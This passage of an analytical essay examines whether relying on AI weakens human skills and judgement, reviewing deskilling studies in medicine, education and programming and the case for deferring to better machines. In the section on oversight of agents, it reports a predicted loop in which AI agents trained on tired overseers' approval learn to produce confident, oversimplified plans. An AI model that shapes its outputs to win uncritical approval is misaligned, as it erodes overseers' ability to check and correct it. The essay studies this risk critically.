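Private citizens have some duties of this kind too. Mill saw voting as a trust that people exercise on behalf of others, and he wanted voters to prove they could read, write and do simple arithmetic. Few people would now accept such a test, let alone one for independent thinking. The man with the microphone also affects others more directly, because he records the people he talks to. Jun adds that his company is trying to replace engineers by capturing everything they do at work, without their explicit consent. Mill's principle would allow limits on that, even if the man is free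 to neglect his own mind.

Paternalism is a weaker objection to default settings than to bans. A company has to decide whether its tutoring program answers at once or first asks the student to try, and either choice influences what students do. Bye and Kuhlmann (2026) argue in *The Epistemic Politics of AI Anthropomorphism* that designs which favour one way of using AI are never neutral. They are criticising safety measures that discourage long conversations, but the point applies equally to designs that make it easy to avoid thinking. If no setting is neutral, choosing one that requires some effort is not in itself paternalistic.

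Even so, some defaults are more respectful than others. An adult who asks a question has told the company what she wants, so the company needs a good reason to withhold the answer. Letting her change the default deals with most of the problem, provided she can find the setting. Defaults are never neutral, but that doesn't justify a setting that adults cannot turn off.

### People who can do more with help

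Handing a mental task to a machine lets some people do things they otherwise couldn't. Suppose Farida speaks English well enough for her job but can't write a formal letter in it. Her landlord wrongly keeps her £900 deposit, and a solicitor would charge more than that to recover it. She uses a chatbot to look up the law and draft a firm letter, and she gets her money back. She still can't write such a letter herself, but she never could, so she has lost no skill. Her agency has grown because she can now act on a choice that was out of reach before.

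Measures that protect people's skills can do the most harm to those with the fewest alternatives. Farida's neighbour, a fluent writer with the same landlord, saves perhaps an hour by using the same chatbot. If a rule required everyone to write a first draft before the chatbot could help, the neighbour would lose that hour, but Farida might lose the £900.

*Outsourcing thinking* raises two objections to this kind of help for second-language writers and people with learning disabilities: changing the words changes the meaning, and people who let a machine choose their words miss the chance to find their own voice. Both are good reasons to write one's own love letters, but they matter little when Farida is trying to get her deposit back. The blogger concedes that the advantage seems greater for people fighting a bureaucracy, but asks what happens when both sides have the same tool. Even if Farida's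 landlord replies with a chatbot of his own, she would still be better off than when only he could write a formal letter.

Danaher makes a similar point about people who are short of money, food or time. Research by Sendhil Mullainathan and Eldar Shafir suggests that such a shortage takes up so much attention that people reason less well about other things. An assistant that handles some of their paperwork could free up attention for dealing with the shortage itself. People with little free time also find it harder to follow advice to keep practising their own planning.

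Bye and Kuhlmann focus mostly on neurodivergent people, whose minds work differently from the majority's. They cite studies in which such people say chatbots suit the way they think. A chatbot has no facial expressions to interpret, doesn't get tired and doesn't penalise an unusual way of talking. They argue that without AI, some users would have no one to talk to.

Bye and Kuhlmann did not measure these benefits themselves, and much of the evidence is users' accounts of their own experience. People can misjudge what helps them. Cheng and colleagues found that participants preferred flattering advice, which made them less willing to apologise. But an average result from the general public doesn't show that an autistic user is mistaken about what helps her think, and researchers would have to study people like her to find out.

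OpenAI's retirement of GPT-4o in 2026 affected an estimated 800,000 users, many of whom protested. Bye and Kuhlmann object that critics treated the protests as a symptom of unhealthy dependence instead of listening to what people said they had lost. They think institutions should start by presuming that users are competent. In their view, a company that restricts a tool people think with should explain what it is changing, whose thinking the change affects and why the change is justified, and should give those people a way to consent or object. They argue that these duties apply even if a chatbot only supports thinking and is not part of anyone's mind.

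This demand is reasonable if it means notice, reasons and a chance to appeal. A company could meet it and still withdraw a model that was reinforcing people's delusions. Requiring every user to agree first would be much less reasonable, because the users in most danger might be the last to consent. Bye and Kuhlmann accept that children and people in crisis can be seriously harmed.

They also say that users are often better placed than institutions to know whether a chatbot extends their thinking or has made them dependent. This is doubtful, because a dependent person might sincerely say that she thinks better with it. Seeing how she copes without it is not enough either, since Otto copes badly without his notebook, but the notebook did not cause his forgetfulness. The useful comparison is with what a person could do before using the tool, or would have learned to do without it. By that standard,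 Otto and Farida have gained, while the man with the assistant may have lost an ability.

If companies owe people reasons for restricting a tool, they surely owe them reasons for making it hard to do without. Bye and Kuhlmann criticise companion apps that deliberately encourage attachment for profit. A tutoring program that always gives the answer first also affects how its users think, and its maker should have to defend that choice.

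## Does using AI weaken people's skills?

A man who no longer plans his week without an AI assistant may have lost the ability, or he may only have stopped using it. The plans he makes with the assistant's help are weak evidence either way. The plans he makes on his first day without it are better evidence, but he might do badly that day because he is rusty or annoyed. If he still plans worse than he used to after a few months on his own, the loss is lasting.

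Researchers have often measured how people perform with AI and just after losing access to it, but seldom months later. Their experiments show fairly clearly that people who let AI do a task for them tend to learn less from the task. There is much less evidence on whether AI weakens skills people already have, and the two main studies of doctors had conflicting results.

### Colonoscopies before and after AI

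In a colonoscopy, a doctor called an endoscopist passes a camera through the bowel to look for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. Endoscopists' performance is commonly measured by their adenoma detection rate, the percentage of examinations in which they find at least one. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) studied 19 endoscopists at four Polish centres, each of whom had performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies. It compared the detection rate in examinations done without AI during the three months before and the three months after the centres introduced an AI tool that marks possible growths on the screen.

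The detection rate fell from 28.4% of 795 examinations to 22.4% of 648. If it had stayed the same, the doctors would have found adenomas in about 39 more patients. Allowing for chance, the true fall could be from 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points.

Random assignment doesn't support this study's main result, although accounts of the study often mention it. The Hospitalist, for example, correctly calls the study retrospective and observational, and correctly says that the centres randomly assigned colonoscopies to AI or no AI. But that assignment was part of a trial that switched the tool on or off according to the date, and it began only once the centres had the tool. Patients were not randomly assigned to the periods before and after the tool arrived, so anything else that changed that winter could explain the fall.

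Poland suspended its bowel cancer screening programme on 1 January 2022, which let the centres take more people from their waiting lists. They performed 795 colonoscopies in the first period and 1,382 in the second, including those done with AI. The new patients may simply have had fewer adenomas. Budzyń and colleagues adjusted for age and sex, and the odds of finding an adenoma were still 31% lower after the centres began using AI. But they did not know why more than a third of the patients had come for an examination, so they could not fully adjust for that. The fall was also steepest at the centres that had started with the highest rates, as one would expect if their rates that autumn had been unusually high.

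The detection rate in the examinations with AI was also puzzlingly low. In earlier randomised trials, similar tools raised the rate by about eight points, which would have taken the Polish doctors to around 36%. They reached only 25.3% with the tool, less than they had managed without it a few months before. The new patients may have had fewer adenomas. Or the doctors may have become so much less attentive that the tool could not make up for it, which is closer to the researchers' interpretation. The study doesn't show which explanation is right.

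Even if AI caused the fall, "deskilling" may be the wrong word for it. These doctors had an average of almost 28 years' experience and are unlikely to have forgotten what an adenoma looks like in three months. Budzyń and colleagues suspect that the doctors became less motivated and less focused when the tool was off. In a letter to the journal, Van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) propose "skill reallocation", in which doctors pay less attention to spotting growths and more to other parts of the job, such as exposing the whole bowel wall. This proposal is a guess, because nobody measured where the Polish doctors' attention went. In a reply, three of the original researchers call their study "hypothesis-generating" and ask for better trials.

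### A Norwegian trial that found no decline

*Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) followed 13 Norwegian endoscopists through 5,013 colonoscopies. Each doctor worked without AI, then with it, then without it again. Seven had done between 100 and 1,000 colonoscopies before the trial, and the other six had done more. The team counted examinations that found at least one polyp of 5 millimetres or larger, because the national registry records this without waiting for laboratory results. Yuichi Mori worked on both this trial and the Polish study.

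| Doctors and measure | Before AI | With AI | Without AI afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poland, experienced (any adenoma) | 28.4% | 25.3% | 22.4% |
| Norway, experienced (polyp of 5 mm or more) | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Norway, less experienced (polyp of 5 mm or more) | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

The less experienced doctors found more polyps with AI. After the AI was removed, neither group's results differed significantly from its results at the start. The less experienced group's apparent gain of four points almost disappeared when the team adjusted for which doctor had done each examination.

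A finding of "no significant change" does not rule out a real change. For the experienced doctors, the data are compatible with anything from a 24% fall in the odds of finding a polyp to a 12% rise, so a modest loss is possible, though probably not one as large as the Polish estimate. The studies also used different measures, so if doctors who are used to AI mainly overlook very small growths, that loss would show up in the Polish study but not in the Norwegian one.

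This trial was not randomised either, since every doctor went through the phases in the same order. The less experienced doctors had been in the study for about two years by the last phase, so ordinary practice may have offset some harm from AI. Three of these doctors did 25 or fewer colonoscopies in that phase.

Pedersen and colleagues suggest another way to reconcile the results. The Polish doctors were still using AI on other days, so on days without it they may have been partly waiting for a box to appear on the screen. The Norwegian doctors had stopped using it altogether and had time to readjust. If that is right, the Polish doctors' decline was a temporary lapse of attention. It would still matter to the patients examined on those days, but fixing it would be much easier than retraining the doctors.

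Pedersen and colleagues also cite a three-year study by Okumura and colleagues, in which detection rates without AI stayed steady after the tool was introduced. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, finds direct evidence of deskilling only in the Polish study and treats that evidence as an early signal. This evidence justifies testing doctors without the tool, which the invented clinic never did, but it doesn't show that AI is making doctors in general worse at their jobs.

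### Schoolchildren who practised with ChatGPT

Controlled experiments are easier to run on learners, because researchers can choose a skill that no participant has yet and randomly assign who gets AI help. These experiments test whether people fail to acquire a skill, not whether they lose one they already have.

*Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (Bastani, Bastani and colleagues, 2024) reports the best-known study, which involved nearly 1,000 students in about fifty classes at a large Turkish high school in autumn 2023. According to PsyPost's *Unrestricted generative AI harms high school math learning*, the students had four 90-minute mathematics sessions, covering about 15% of the term's curriculum. One group practised with only their textbooks and notes. A second had "GPT Base", which worked much like ordinary ChatGPT. A third had "GPT Tutor", which used teachers' input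 and gave hints instead of answers.

KQED's *Kids who use ChatGPT as a study assistant do worse on tests* reports that, during practice, students with GPT Base solved 48% more problems correctly than those with textbooks, and students with GPT Tutor solved 127% more. When all the students then took a test without AI, the GPT Base group scored 17% worse than the textbook group. If the textbook group had averaged 60 marks, the GPT Base group would have averaged about 50. The GPT Tutor group did about as well as the textbook group.

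Bastani and colleagues conclude that students used the ordinary chatbot as a "crutch", and that the tutor's safeguards largely removed the harm. Students with the tutor solved more than twice as many practice problems as classmates with a textbook but learned no more, so a teacher who judged the tutor by the practice sessions would have greatly overestimated its benefit.

### Programmers and consultants learning on the job

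Workers often have to learn something new while finishing a task, which makes it tempting to let AI do the unfamiliar part. Shen and Tamkin (2026), in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, gave 52 programmers up to 35 minutes to write two short programs with Trio, a Python library that none of them had used. Trio helps a program do several things at once. Half of the programmers, chosen at random, could ask an AI assistant that could write the complete solution, and everyone could search the web. All of them then took a 14-question quiz on Trio without AI.

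Programmers who had used AI averaged about 50% on the quiz, against about 65% for the others. The difference was 4.15 points out of 27, or 15 percentage points, although the paper rounds it up to 17%. The gap was widest on questions about finding faults in code, the skill a person most needs to check an AI's work. During the task, the typical programmer without AI had run into three errors and had to fix them, compared with one for the typical AI user.

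The AI group was not significantly faster, partly because some people spent up to 11 minutes writing questions to the assistant. But all 26 people in the AI group finished, while four of the 26 without AI ran out of time.

The study had so few participants that the size of the effect is very uncertain. Shen and Tamkin estimate it at 0.74 standard deviations, and a rough calculation gives a plausible range of 0.2 to 1.3. The programmers took the quiz straight afterwards, received a flat fee, and had no reason to care about Trio beyond that hour. Someone who needed the library for work might have studied the AI's code more carefully. In *How does AI impact skill formation?*, the software engineer Goedecke questions whether the study proves that AI makes people "slower and dumber", as some readers concluded. It doesn't show that they are slower, and failing to learn a library in half an hour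 doesn't make people less intelligent. Shen worked on the study as part of a fellowship at Anthropic, where Tamkin is employed, but the result ran against the company's commercial interest.

A much larger experiment, reported in *GenAI as an Exoskeleton* by Wiles, Krayer and colleagues, found no such harm. The researchers randomly assigned 986 Boston Consulting Group staff to use ChatGPT or ordinary web resources for data science tasks beyond their usual skills. Only 487 people finished both tasks, so the often-quoted figure of nearly 1,000 consultants overstates the evidence. However, similar proportions dropped out of each group.

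On a coding task, the consultants with ChatGPT scored 14 percentage points below professional data scientists, while those without it scored 63 points below. But the two groups did equally well on five technical questions afterwards, when neither could use ChatGPT. The researchers compare the tool to an exoskeleton, a wearable frame that adds strength only while it is on.

The ChatGPT users gained no extra knowledge, but they also knew no less than colleagues who had attempted the same tasks without it. The quiz may have been too crude to detect a difference, since one question asked only for the chance of three heads in three coin tosses. Or the tasks may have been too hard for the consultants without ChatGPT to learn much from. They mostly failed at the coding, while most of Shen and Tamkin's programmers could solve the problems by themselves and learned by doing so. If people learn little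 from tasks they fail, AI reduces learning most on problems they could have solved with some effort.

The consultants who used ChatGPT also became worse at judging what it could do. After the tasks, they were 5 to 10 percentage points more confident than those who had not used it that it could solve problems it could not solve.

### People who give up sooner

Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026), in *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, tested whether very brief use of AI affects how people work afterwards. They ran three randomised experiments with a total of 1,222 people, two on fractions and one on reading comprehension. In the first, 354 Americans worked through 15 fraction problems. For the first 12, some had an AI assistant that would give them the answer if they typed "answer?", but it was then removed without warning. On the last three problems, the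 people who had used the assistant solved 57% and skipped 20%, while those who had worked alone throughout solved 74% and skipped 11%.

That comparison was unfair to AI, as Liu and colleagues acknowledge. They had excluded anybody who solved fewer than three of the first 12 problems, to remove people who couldn't do fractions. People with the AI assistant could pass this check even if they couldn't do fractions. The rule removed 43 of the 163 people who worked alone but only six of the 191 with AI, so more people who were weak at maths remained in the AI group.

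The second experiment fixed this by testing everyone before the AI appeared. The people without AI were given a panel of worked examples that disappeared when the AI did, in case the sudden change was itself distracting. Among the 585 people analysed, those who had used AI solved 71% of the final problems and the others solved 77%. The AI users also skipped slightly more problems, 10% against 7%, but that difference could easily be chance.

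The gap in correct answers therefore shrank from 17 percentage points to six once the comparison was fair. It is still striking that 15 minutes could have any effect on adults doing school arithmetic. The AI users had probably practised less that day or lost the inclination to try, particularly as their pay did not depend on their answers. They would not have forgotten fractions in that time. Liu and colleagues worry that such effects could build up over months of daily use. That is plausible, but people might equally recover after a few problems on their own. The experiment stopped after three problems, so it can't show which.

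### Signs of a longer effect

Rismanchian, Uzun and colleagues (2026), in *Faster Completion, Less Learning*, looked for a longer-term effect in ten years of records from ALEKS, an online mathematics platform. They compared word problems with graph problems. A student can paste a word problem into a chatbot and copy back the answer in seconds. Graph problems are much harder to give to a chatbot because the student has to read a plot and move things around on the screen.

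After ChatGPT's release in late 2022, the time college students spent on word problems gradually fell relative to the time they spent on graph problems. The drop reached 27% in less than three years. It was 31% among high school students and 9% among middle school students, with no detectable change among ten- and eleven-year-olds. When college students took a placement test under supervision, their time on word problems did not fall. This pattern is hard to explain unless students were using AI when unsupervised.

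The researchers then checked whether students still knew the material, using 6,698 answers to questions that the platform had set at random in supervised tests. The odds of a correct answer to a word problem fell by 25% relative to graph problems over the same period. For a student who would once have got 60% right, that means about 53%, but the estimate is imprecise and the true figure could be anywhere from 46% to just under 60%.

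In unsupervised tests, the odds of a correct answer to a word problem rose by 85%. Rismanchian and colleagues think the contrast between this rise and the fall in supervised tests rules out other explanations, such as changes in the curriculum or in who took the tests, but the rise and the fall could have separate causes. If students' reading had got worse for reasons unrelated to AI, for example, they would do worse on supervised word problems but could still use a chatbot to do better on unsupervised ones. The records also don't show who used AI, so the researchers could not check whether the students who used it most forgot the most. Even so, this is some of the best evidence that the harm seen in short experiments also occurs in ordinary study and lasts until later tests.

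There is also a little experimental support. Liu and colleagues cite a 2025 trial by Barcaui, in which undergraduates who had used AI for their coursework showed a lasting drop in performance.

Evidence from working programmers, however, suggests that ChatGPT had not weakened beginners' skills. Kreitmeir and Raschky used Italy's temporary ban on ChatGPT in 2023 as a natural experiment, studying 36,000 users of GitHub, a site where programmers share code. *AI and jobs. A review of theory, estimates, and evidence* (2025) reports that less experienced programmers worked faster and wrote better code without ChatGPT, while experienced ones became slightly slower at routine tasks. If the tool had already damaged the beginners' skills, they should have struggled without it. But ChatGPT was only a few months old and made many more mistakes than current models, so the study is weak evidence about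 people who have relied on a good assistant for years.

### Brain recordings and surveys

*Your Brain on ChatGPT*, a 2025 preprint from the MIT Media Lab, is one of the most widely discussed studies and also one of the weakest. Kosmyna and colleagues asked 54 people to write essays over three sessions with ChatGPT, a search engine or no help, while electrodes on the scalp recorded their brain activity. According to *PAUSE* (2026), the ChatGPT users had the weakest connectivity, meaning that activity in different parts of the brain was less closely linked. They also felt the least ownership of their essays and had trouble remembering what they wrote. Some of these differences remained in a fourth session, when people who had used ChatGPT wrote without it, and the researchers called this "cognitive debt".

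Stanković, Hirche and colleagues (2026), in *Comment on: Your Brain on ChatGPT*, found serious problems with the original study. They calculate that its design needed about 159 people. Only 18 returned for the fourth session, which matters most for any lasting effect, and they were divided between two conditions. The original team ran up to 1,000 statistical tests on the brain recordings without making clear how it had allowed for false positives, which are almost certain among so many tests. It also reported one fourth-session result in opposite directions in different parts of its paper.

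The comment raises a more basic doubt about what the measurements mean. Lower connectivity could reflect a different strategy or less motivation, and doesn't by itself show that somebody is thinking less well. People who used a search engine could quote from their essays as well as those who had no help, which doesn't fit well with the idea that mental debt grows with the amount of outside help. We should also expect people to remember less of an essay that a chatbot wrote. A manager who signs a letter drafted by an assistant would have the same trouble quoting it, but that wouldn't show that her memory had been damaged.

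Surveys cover more people but can't establish causation. *PAUSE* describes a 2025 study by Gerlich of 666 people, in which those who used AI tools more tended to score lower on critical thinking. The link was strongest among younger people, and cognitive offloading appeared to account for part of it. AI may have weakened their thinking, or people who dislike hard thinking may use AI more. Age, education and type of work could also affect both AI use and critical thinking scores.

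Lee and colleagues (2025) surveyed knowledge workers, who said they put less mental effort into tasks when they used generative AI. Shen and Tamkin point out that surveys like these may not capture the effects of AI itself. Labour-saving tools are also meant to reduce effort. People who drive automatic cars put less effort into changing gear and may drive just as well, so researchers would need to test how well the workers reason without AI before concluding that the reduced effort had weakened their reasoning.

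### Asking for answers or asking for explanations

Averages hide large differences between users. Shen and Tamkin watched recordings of the programmers in their study working and sorted most of the AI users into six groups.

| How they used the assistant | People | Average quiz score | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had it write all the code | 4 | 39% | 19.5 minutes |
| Asked questions at first, then had it write the rest | 4 | 35% | 22 minutes |
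| Had it repeatedly fix or check their code | 4 | 24% | 31 minutes |
| Asked only about concepts and fixed their own errors | 7 | 65% | 22 minutes |
| Asked for code together with an explanation | 3 | 68% | 24 minutes |
| Had it write code, then asked questions to understand it | 2 | 86% | 24 minutes |

People who used AI but tried to understand the code scored about as well on the quiz as those who had no AI, and most of them took only a few minutes longer than those who had the AI do everything. People who kept asking the assistant to fix things scored worst and were also the slowest. Retyping the AI's code instead of pasting it made no noticeable difference to quiz scores, which suggests that effort helps only when it goes into understanding the idea people are meant to learn.

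Liu and colleagues found something similar in their second experiment. People who said they had mainly asked the AI for answers solved 65% of problems when they later worked without it. Those who had asked for hints or clarification solved 76%, almost the same as people who never had AI. *Patterns of Learner-AI Interaction and Academic Performance in an Object-Oriented Programming Course* (2026) cites earlier research in which students who asked for explanations also tended to benefit more than those who asked for solutions.

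These people chose for themselves how to use the AI, and the curious or capable ones may have chosen differently, so the results don't show that anyone can avoid the harm by asking better questions. The 37 people in Liu's experiment who had access to the assistant and didn't use it later solved 89% of the problems, more than any other group. Not using the assistant surely didn't improve their mathematics, so they were probably better at it or more determined to begin with, although their scores on a short and easy pretest were not significantly different. The groups in the table are also very small, and the score of 86% comes from two people.

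Researchers can avoid this problem by randomly assigning the kind of help people get, as Bastani and colleagues did with their two chatbots. Students whose chatbot gave hints did better on the test than students whose chatbot gave answers, and neither group had chosen its chatbot. This result is the best reason to think that how people use AI matters.

*AI-Assisted Help-Seeking Trajectories in Programming Education from an SRL-Informed Perspective* (2026) sorted students' exchanges with an AI into five patterns, including single requests and long rounds of debugging. The number of times students submitted their code differed a good deal between patterns, but their scores did not differ much. The students did the scored work with AI, so those with similar scores may still differ in how well they can program alone.

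### What would settle the question

*Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) classifies existing studies by whether they randomly assigned access to AI and whether they measured what people could do without it. Its own data show why both matter. Students scored far higher on assignments with AI available than in supervised exams without it, but the exams also differed in format, timing and stakes, so the gap can't be attributed to AI.

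A decisive study of skilled workers would need to last much longer than existing experiments. Suppose 20 hospitals plan to buy a tool that reads scans. A lottery could decide which ten get it now and which ten wait two years. Before the tool arrives, and every six months afterwards, doctors at all 20 would read a set of old scans without AI. The researchers would know which patients had cancer. Each set would be equally difficult, so a change in the hospitals' patients could not affect the result, as it may have in Poland. The waiting hospitals would show how much doctors improve or decline without the tool.

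After two years, the first ten hospitals would switch the tool off for three months, if they could do so safely, and test their doctors at the beginning and end. If the gap closed, that would suggest the doctors had lost habits of attention, while a gap that remained would be the first good evidence that AI had caused a lasting loss of skill in experienced people. The researchers would also record how many cancers the doctors found with the tool, so that hospitals could weigh any loss of skill against the gain for patients.

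The trial would have to be fairly large. If doctors find 85% of cancers unaided, and the researchers want an 80% chance of detecting a fall to 80%, each group would need to make about 900 readings of scans that show cancer. That number might double because readings by the same doctor tend to be similar. Thirty doctors in each group, each reading 60 such scans per round of tests, would be about enough. The Polish study had 19 doctors and the Norwegian one had 13.

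For learners, the trial should also vary the kind of help. Apprentices could be randomly assigned to an assistant that answers immediately, one that asks them to try first, or no assistant, and then take the same supervised exam a year after they finish. The hardest part may be keeping the group without an assistant from using AI. In Shen and Tamkin's first pilot, about 35% of participants broke the rule against using AI, and firmer warnings only reduced this to about 25%. The researchers eventually switched to another recruitment platform and checked screen recordings, which would be difficult to do for a year.

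If such a trial compared ways of working that carry over to new models, such as seeing the answer first or attempting the problem first, its results would be useful even if developers replaced the assistant before the trial ended.

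## Does human judgement matter when the machine is better?

Suppose a trial like this found that doctors lose skill when they work with AI. A hospital could reply that the loss doesn't matter, because its patients now get the machine's judgement, which is better than the doctors' ever was. This is the hardest case for anyone who wants to protect human judgement, because many worries about AI concern machines that fail, flatter or mislead, and a good enough machine would do none of these.

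### How far ahead the machines are

Microsoft AI's *Building Medical Superintelligence* (October 2026) presented MAI-DxO, a system that diagnoses patients by asking questions and ordering tests. According to EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026), the system correctly diagnosed 83% of 304 very hard cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*. Doctors got 36% right with textbooks and online references, and 22% without them. On a separate set of more typical emergency cases, the system scored 80% and the doctors 47%.

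All these cases were simulated. *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models* (Nori, Daswani and colleagues, 2025) describes an earlier version of the test. Each case begins with two or three sentences about a patient. The doctor or AI then asks questions and orders tests before committing to one diagnosis. An AI model with the full case file acts as a gatekeeper and reveals only the findings they request. If the file doesn't contain a test result, the gatekeeper makes up a plausible one, because "not available" would hint that the test was the wrong one to order. Another model scores the diagnosis out of five. A score of four or more counts as correct, since the patient's treatment would be largely the same as with the true diagnosis.

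This test is much closer to medicine than a multiple-choice exam, but it leaves out a lot. The gatekeeper answers in clear clinical language, whereas a real patient may be frightened or confused and never mention the symptom that matters. A doctor taking the test can't notice that a patient looks sicker than their results suggest. All the journal's cases have a diagnosis worth publishing, so they don't show how often the system would alarm people who have nothing seriously wrong. EconoTimes notes that the doctors worked alone, without specialist teams, and that the test did not measure treatment or whether patients got better. Researchers writing in *Nature Medicine* want standard tests that reflect the complexity of real clinics before hospitals use such systems, according to GMJ News' *Medical AI needs rigorous superintelligence tests, Nature Medicine warns* (2026).

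These gaps are good reasons to run trials with patients, and Microsoft is planning one with a Boston hospital, but they don't give us good reason to expect doctors to do better than the machine. Human Progress' *AI Is Starting to Beat Doctors at Making Correct Diagnoses* quotes a report on another study, in which a language model gave the correct or a very close diagnosis in about 67% of early emergency-room cases, compared with roughly 50% to 55% for doctors. That lead is smaller than in Microsoft's simulations, but AI did better in both studies, so it makes sense to assume that the machine is better at diagnosis and ask what follows.

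### Why deferring makes sense each time

Joseph Raz gave one of the best-known accounts of when people should follow an authority. In *The Morality of Freedom* (1986), he argued that an authority is normally legitimate if people who follow it act better on the reasons they already have than they would by deciding for themselves. A hiker who wants to get down a mountain before dark, for example, should follow a guide who knows the paths. Raz was mainly thinking of governments, but his test is easy to apply to a machine. If a machine reads scans more accurately than a doctor does, following it serves the doctor's own aim of reading them correctly.

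Raz also thought that an authority's instruction should replace a person's own weighing of the reasons, rather than be added as one more consideration. A hypothetical example shows why this can make sense. Suppose a machine misreads 5% of scans and a practised doctor misreads 10%, each scan either shows cancer or doesn't, and the two make their mistakes independently. Out of 1,000 scans, they will disagree about 140. The machine will be right about 95 of these and the doctor about 45. Unless she has some way of telling which 45, she does best to accept the machine's answer every time.

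Suppose she defers to the machine for years, and her error rate rises to 20% through lack of practice. This gives her more reason to defer, because she and the machine will now disagree on about 230 scans, and the machine will be right on about 190 of them, or 83% instead of 68%.

In *The Death of Judgment?*, an essay whose abstract appears in Legal Theory Blog's *Smith on Artificial Agency and the Surrender of Human Agency* (2026), the legal scholar Thomas A. Smith considers machine advice that is reliably better than a person's own judgement. He accepts that following such advice is often rational, but argues that doing so throughout a career may erode the capacities on which meaningful human control depends. Institutions can add to the problem by asking people to justify a decision only when they depart from the machine's recommendation. If a doctor has to explain her mistakes when she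 overrules the machine but not when she follows it, she may stop speaking up even about the scans she is sure of.

Immanuel Kant described a similar dependence in his 1784 essay "What Is Enlightenment?". He called it immaturity, the inability to use one's own understanding without someone else's guidance. He thought people were to blame for it when they had enough understanding but lacked the resolve and courage to use it. His examples include relying on a book in place of one's own understanding, on a pastor in place of one's conscience and on a doctor to decide one's diet. He urged people to have the courage to think for themselves.

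Smith argues that Kant's explanation of dependence doesn't fit someone who defers to a better machine. Such a person doesn't lack courage. She became dependent through a series of decisions that were each sound, so urging her to be braver won't cure her dependence. In the scan example, following that advice would also harm her patients. Part of Kant's description still fits, however. He saw that dependence can become almost second nature, and that people whose guardians never let them try really are unable, for a time, to think for themselves.

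A hospital can also apply Raz's test to a doctor's whole career instead of a single scan. She has a reason to read today's scan correctly, and a reason to still be able to read scans in five years if anybody will need her to. Whether she should always defer to the machine then depends on how likely that need is and how much skill she would lose by deferring.

### Taking over when something goes wrong

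Bainbridge's (1983) warning about unused skills concerned industrial operators who watch an automatic process and take over if it fails. They need manual skill to control the process and cognitive skill to work out what has gone wrong. An experienced operator can change a plant's output level with very few adjustments, while an inexperienced one keeps overshooting and correcting. After years of watching a screen, the experienced operator may perform like a beginner. Ironically, engineers automate a job because people are unreliable, then depend on those same people in situations too difficult to automate.

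Human Factors 101's *The Ironies of Automation* (2020) explains that automation can also make the rest of a job harder by removing the easy parts. A doctor who sees only the doubtful scans may lose her sense of what an ordinary one looks like. Bainbridge suggested that the most successful automatic systems may need the most investment in training, because their operators rarely have to step in.

Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, extend the argument to AI agents, which carry out long tasks in many steps. The person using an agent often also oversees it. She has to pursue her own goal while following the agent's plan, approving its actions and judging whether each step is safe. The agent produces plans, messages and code faster than she can read them, and after enough requests she may approve them without paying much attention. In one study the paper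 cites, experienced programmers assumed that an agent would do what its plan described, and that code was correct if it passed its automated tests.

The researchers conclude that "oversight degrades the overseer" and describe how this could make the agents worse. If tired overseers approve whatever sounds confident, training on their approval may reward confident summaries and oversimplified plans, which would make it even harder for people to pay proper attention.

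There is decent evidence that people check a machine less carefully when checking takes effort, and it includes the randomised experiment that Bengio and colleagues cite. There is weaker evidence that overseeing an agent does lasting damage to someone's abilities. Mitchell and colleagues rely partly on programmers' self-reports and on the MIT brain-recording study, which had serious statistical problems. The training loop they predict is plausible, but nobody has yet observed it from start to finish.

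They reply to the objection that people will learn how far to trust agents, as they did with search engines. They point out that a search engine returns pages for the user to evaluate, whereas an agent takes actions that the user is supposed to authorise, and that agents are changing faster than people can adjust. They also doubt that better alignment will make overseers unnecessary, partly because people who use the same system may want conflicting things. They would rather have developers and employers support overseers, for example by giving them regular work to do without AI.

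### When a human check makes things worse

Mitchell and colleagues accept that having an overseer does not guarantee reliable oversight. A critic could go further and argue that when the machine is better, a human check does harm. In the scan example, the clinic's error rate would rise from 5% to 10% if the practised doctor always had the last word. If she overruled the machine in half of their disagreements, chosen at random, the rate would be 7.5%. Microsoft's hard cases are even less favourable to people. If the doctors with references and the AI system made their mistakes independently, the system would be right in about nine out of ten cases where only one of the two was right.

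An overseer who never overrules the machine can also do harm. The hospital pays for her time, but its error rate is still 5%. Patients and managers take her signature to mean that somebody has checked, so the hospital may see no need for better protection, such as a second system from a different developer.

A human check improves accuracy only if the person can tell, at least some of the time, when the machine is wrong. A doctor might know that the hospital replaced its scanner last week, or that the patient once had an operation that doesn't appear in the file. Suppose the machine makes 50 errors in 1,000 scans, and she overrules it on 20 of them and is right about 15. She corrects 15 errors and adds 5, so the total falls to 40. Her check is worth having, but approving scans all day will not teach other doctors to recognize the machine's errors.

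### What practice costs and when it pays

The clinic has to decide whether to keep its doctors in practice. On the same invented figures, the machine misreads 5% of scans, a practised doctor 10% and an unpractised one 20%. If doctors can stay in practice by reading one scan in ten without the machine, their error rate on those scans is five percentage points higher than the machine's, which adds 0.5 points to the clinic's overall error rate. For a clinic that reads 10,000 scans a year, that is 50 extra mistakes.

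The benefit comes when the machine is unavailable. If *u* is the share of scans for which this happens, the error rates in per cent are:

Without practice: 5 × (1 − u) + 20 × u

With practice: 5.5 × (1 − u) + 10 × u

These are equal when *u* is 0.5 divided by 10.5, or about 4.8%. Practice reduces errors only if the machine is unavailable for more than about 5% of scans, equivalent to 17 or 18 days a year.

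| Scans for which the machine is unavailable | Errors per 10,000 scans without practice | Errors per 10,000 scans with practice |
|---|---|---|
| None | 500 | 550 |
| 1% | 515 | 555 |
| 5% | 575 | 573 |
| 10% | 650 | 595 |

Few hospitals would tolerate a machine that broke down that often, so on these figures the clinic should let its doctors lose their skill. The answer changes if practice puts fewer patients at risk. If one scan in fifty were enough to stay in practice, the threshold would drop to about 1%. If the doctors could practise on old scans with known results, no patient would face extra risk, and practice would take only the doctors' time.

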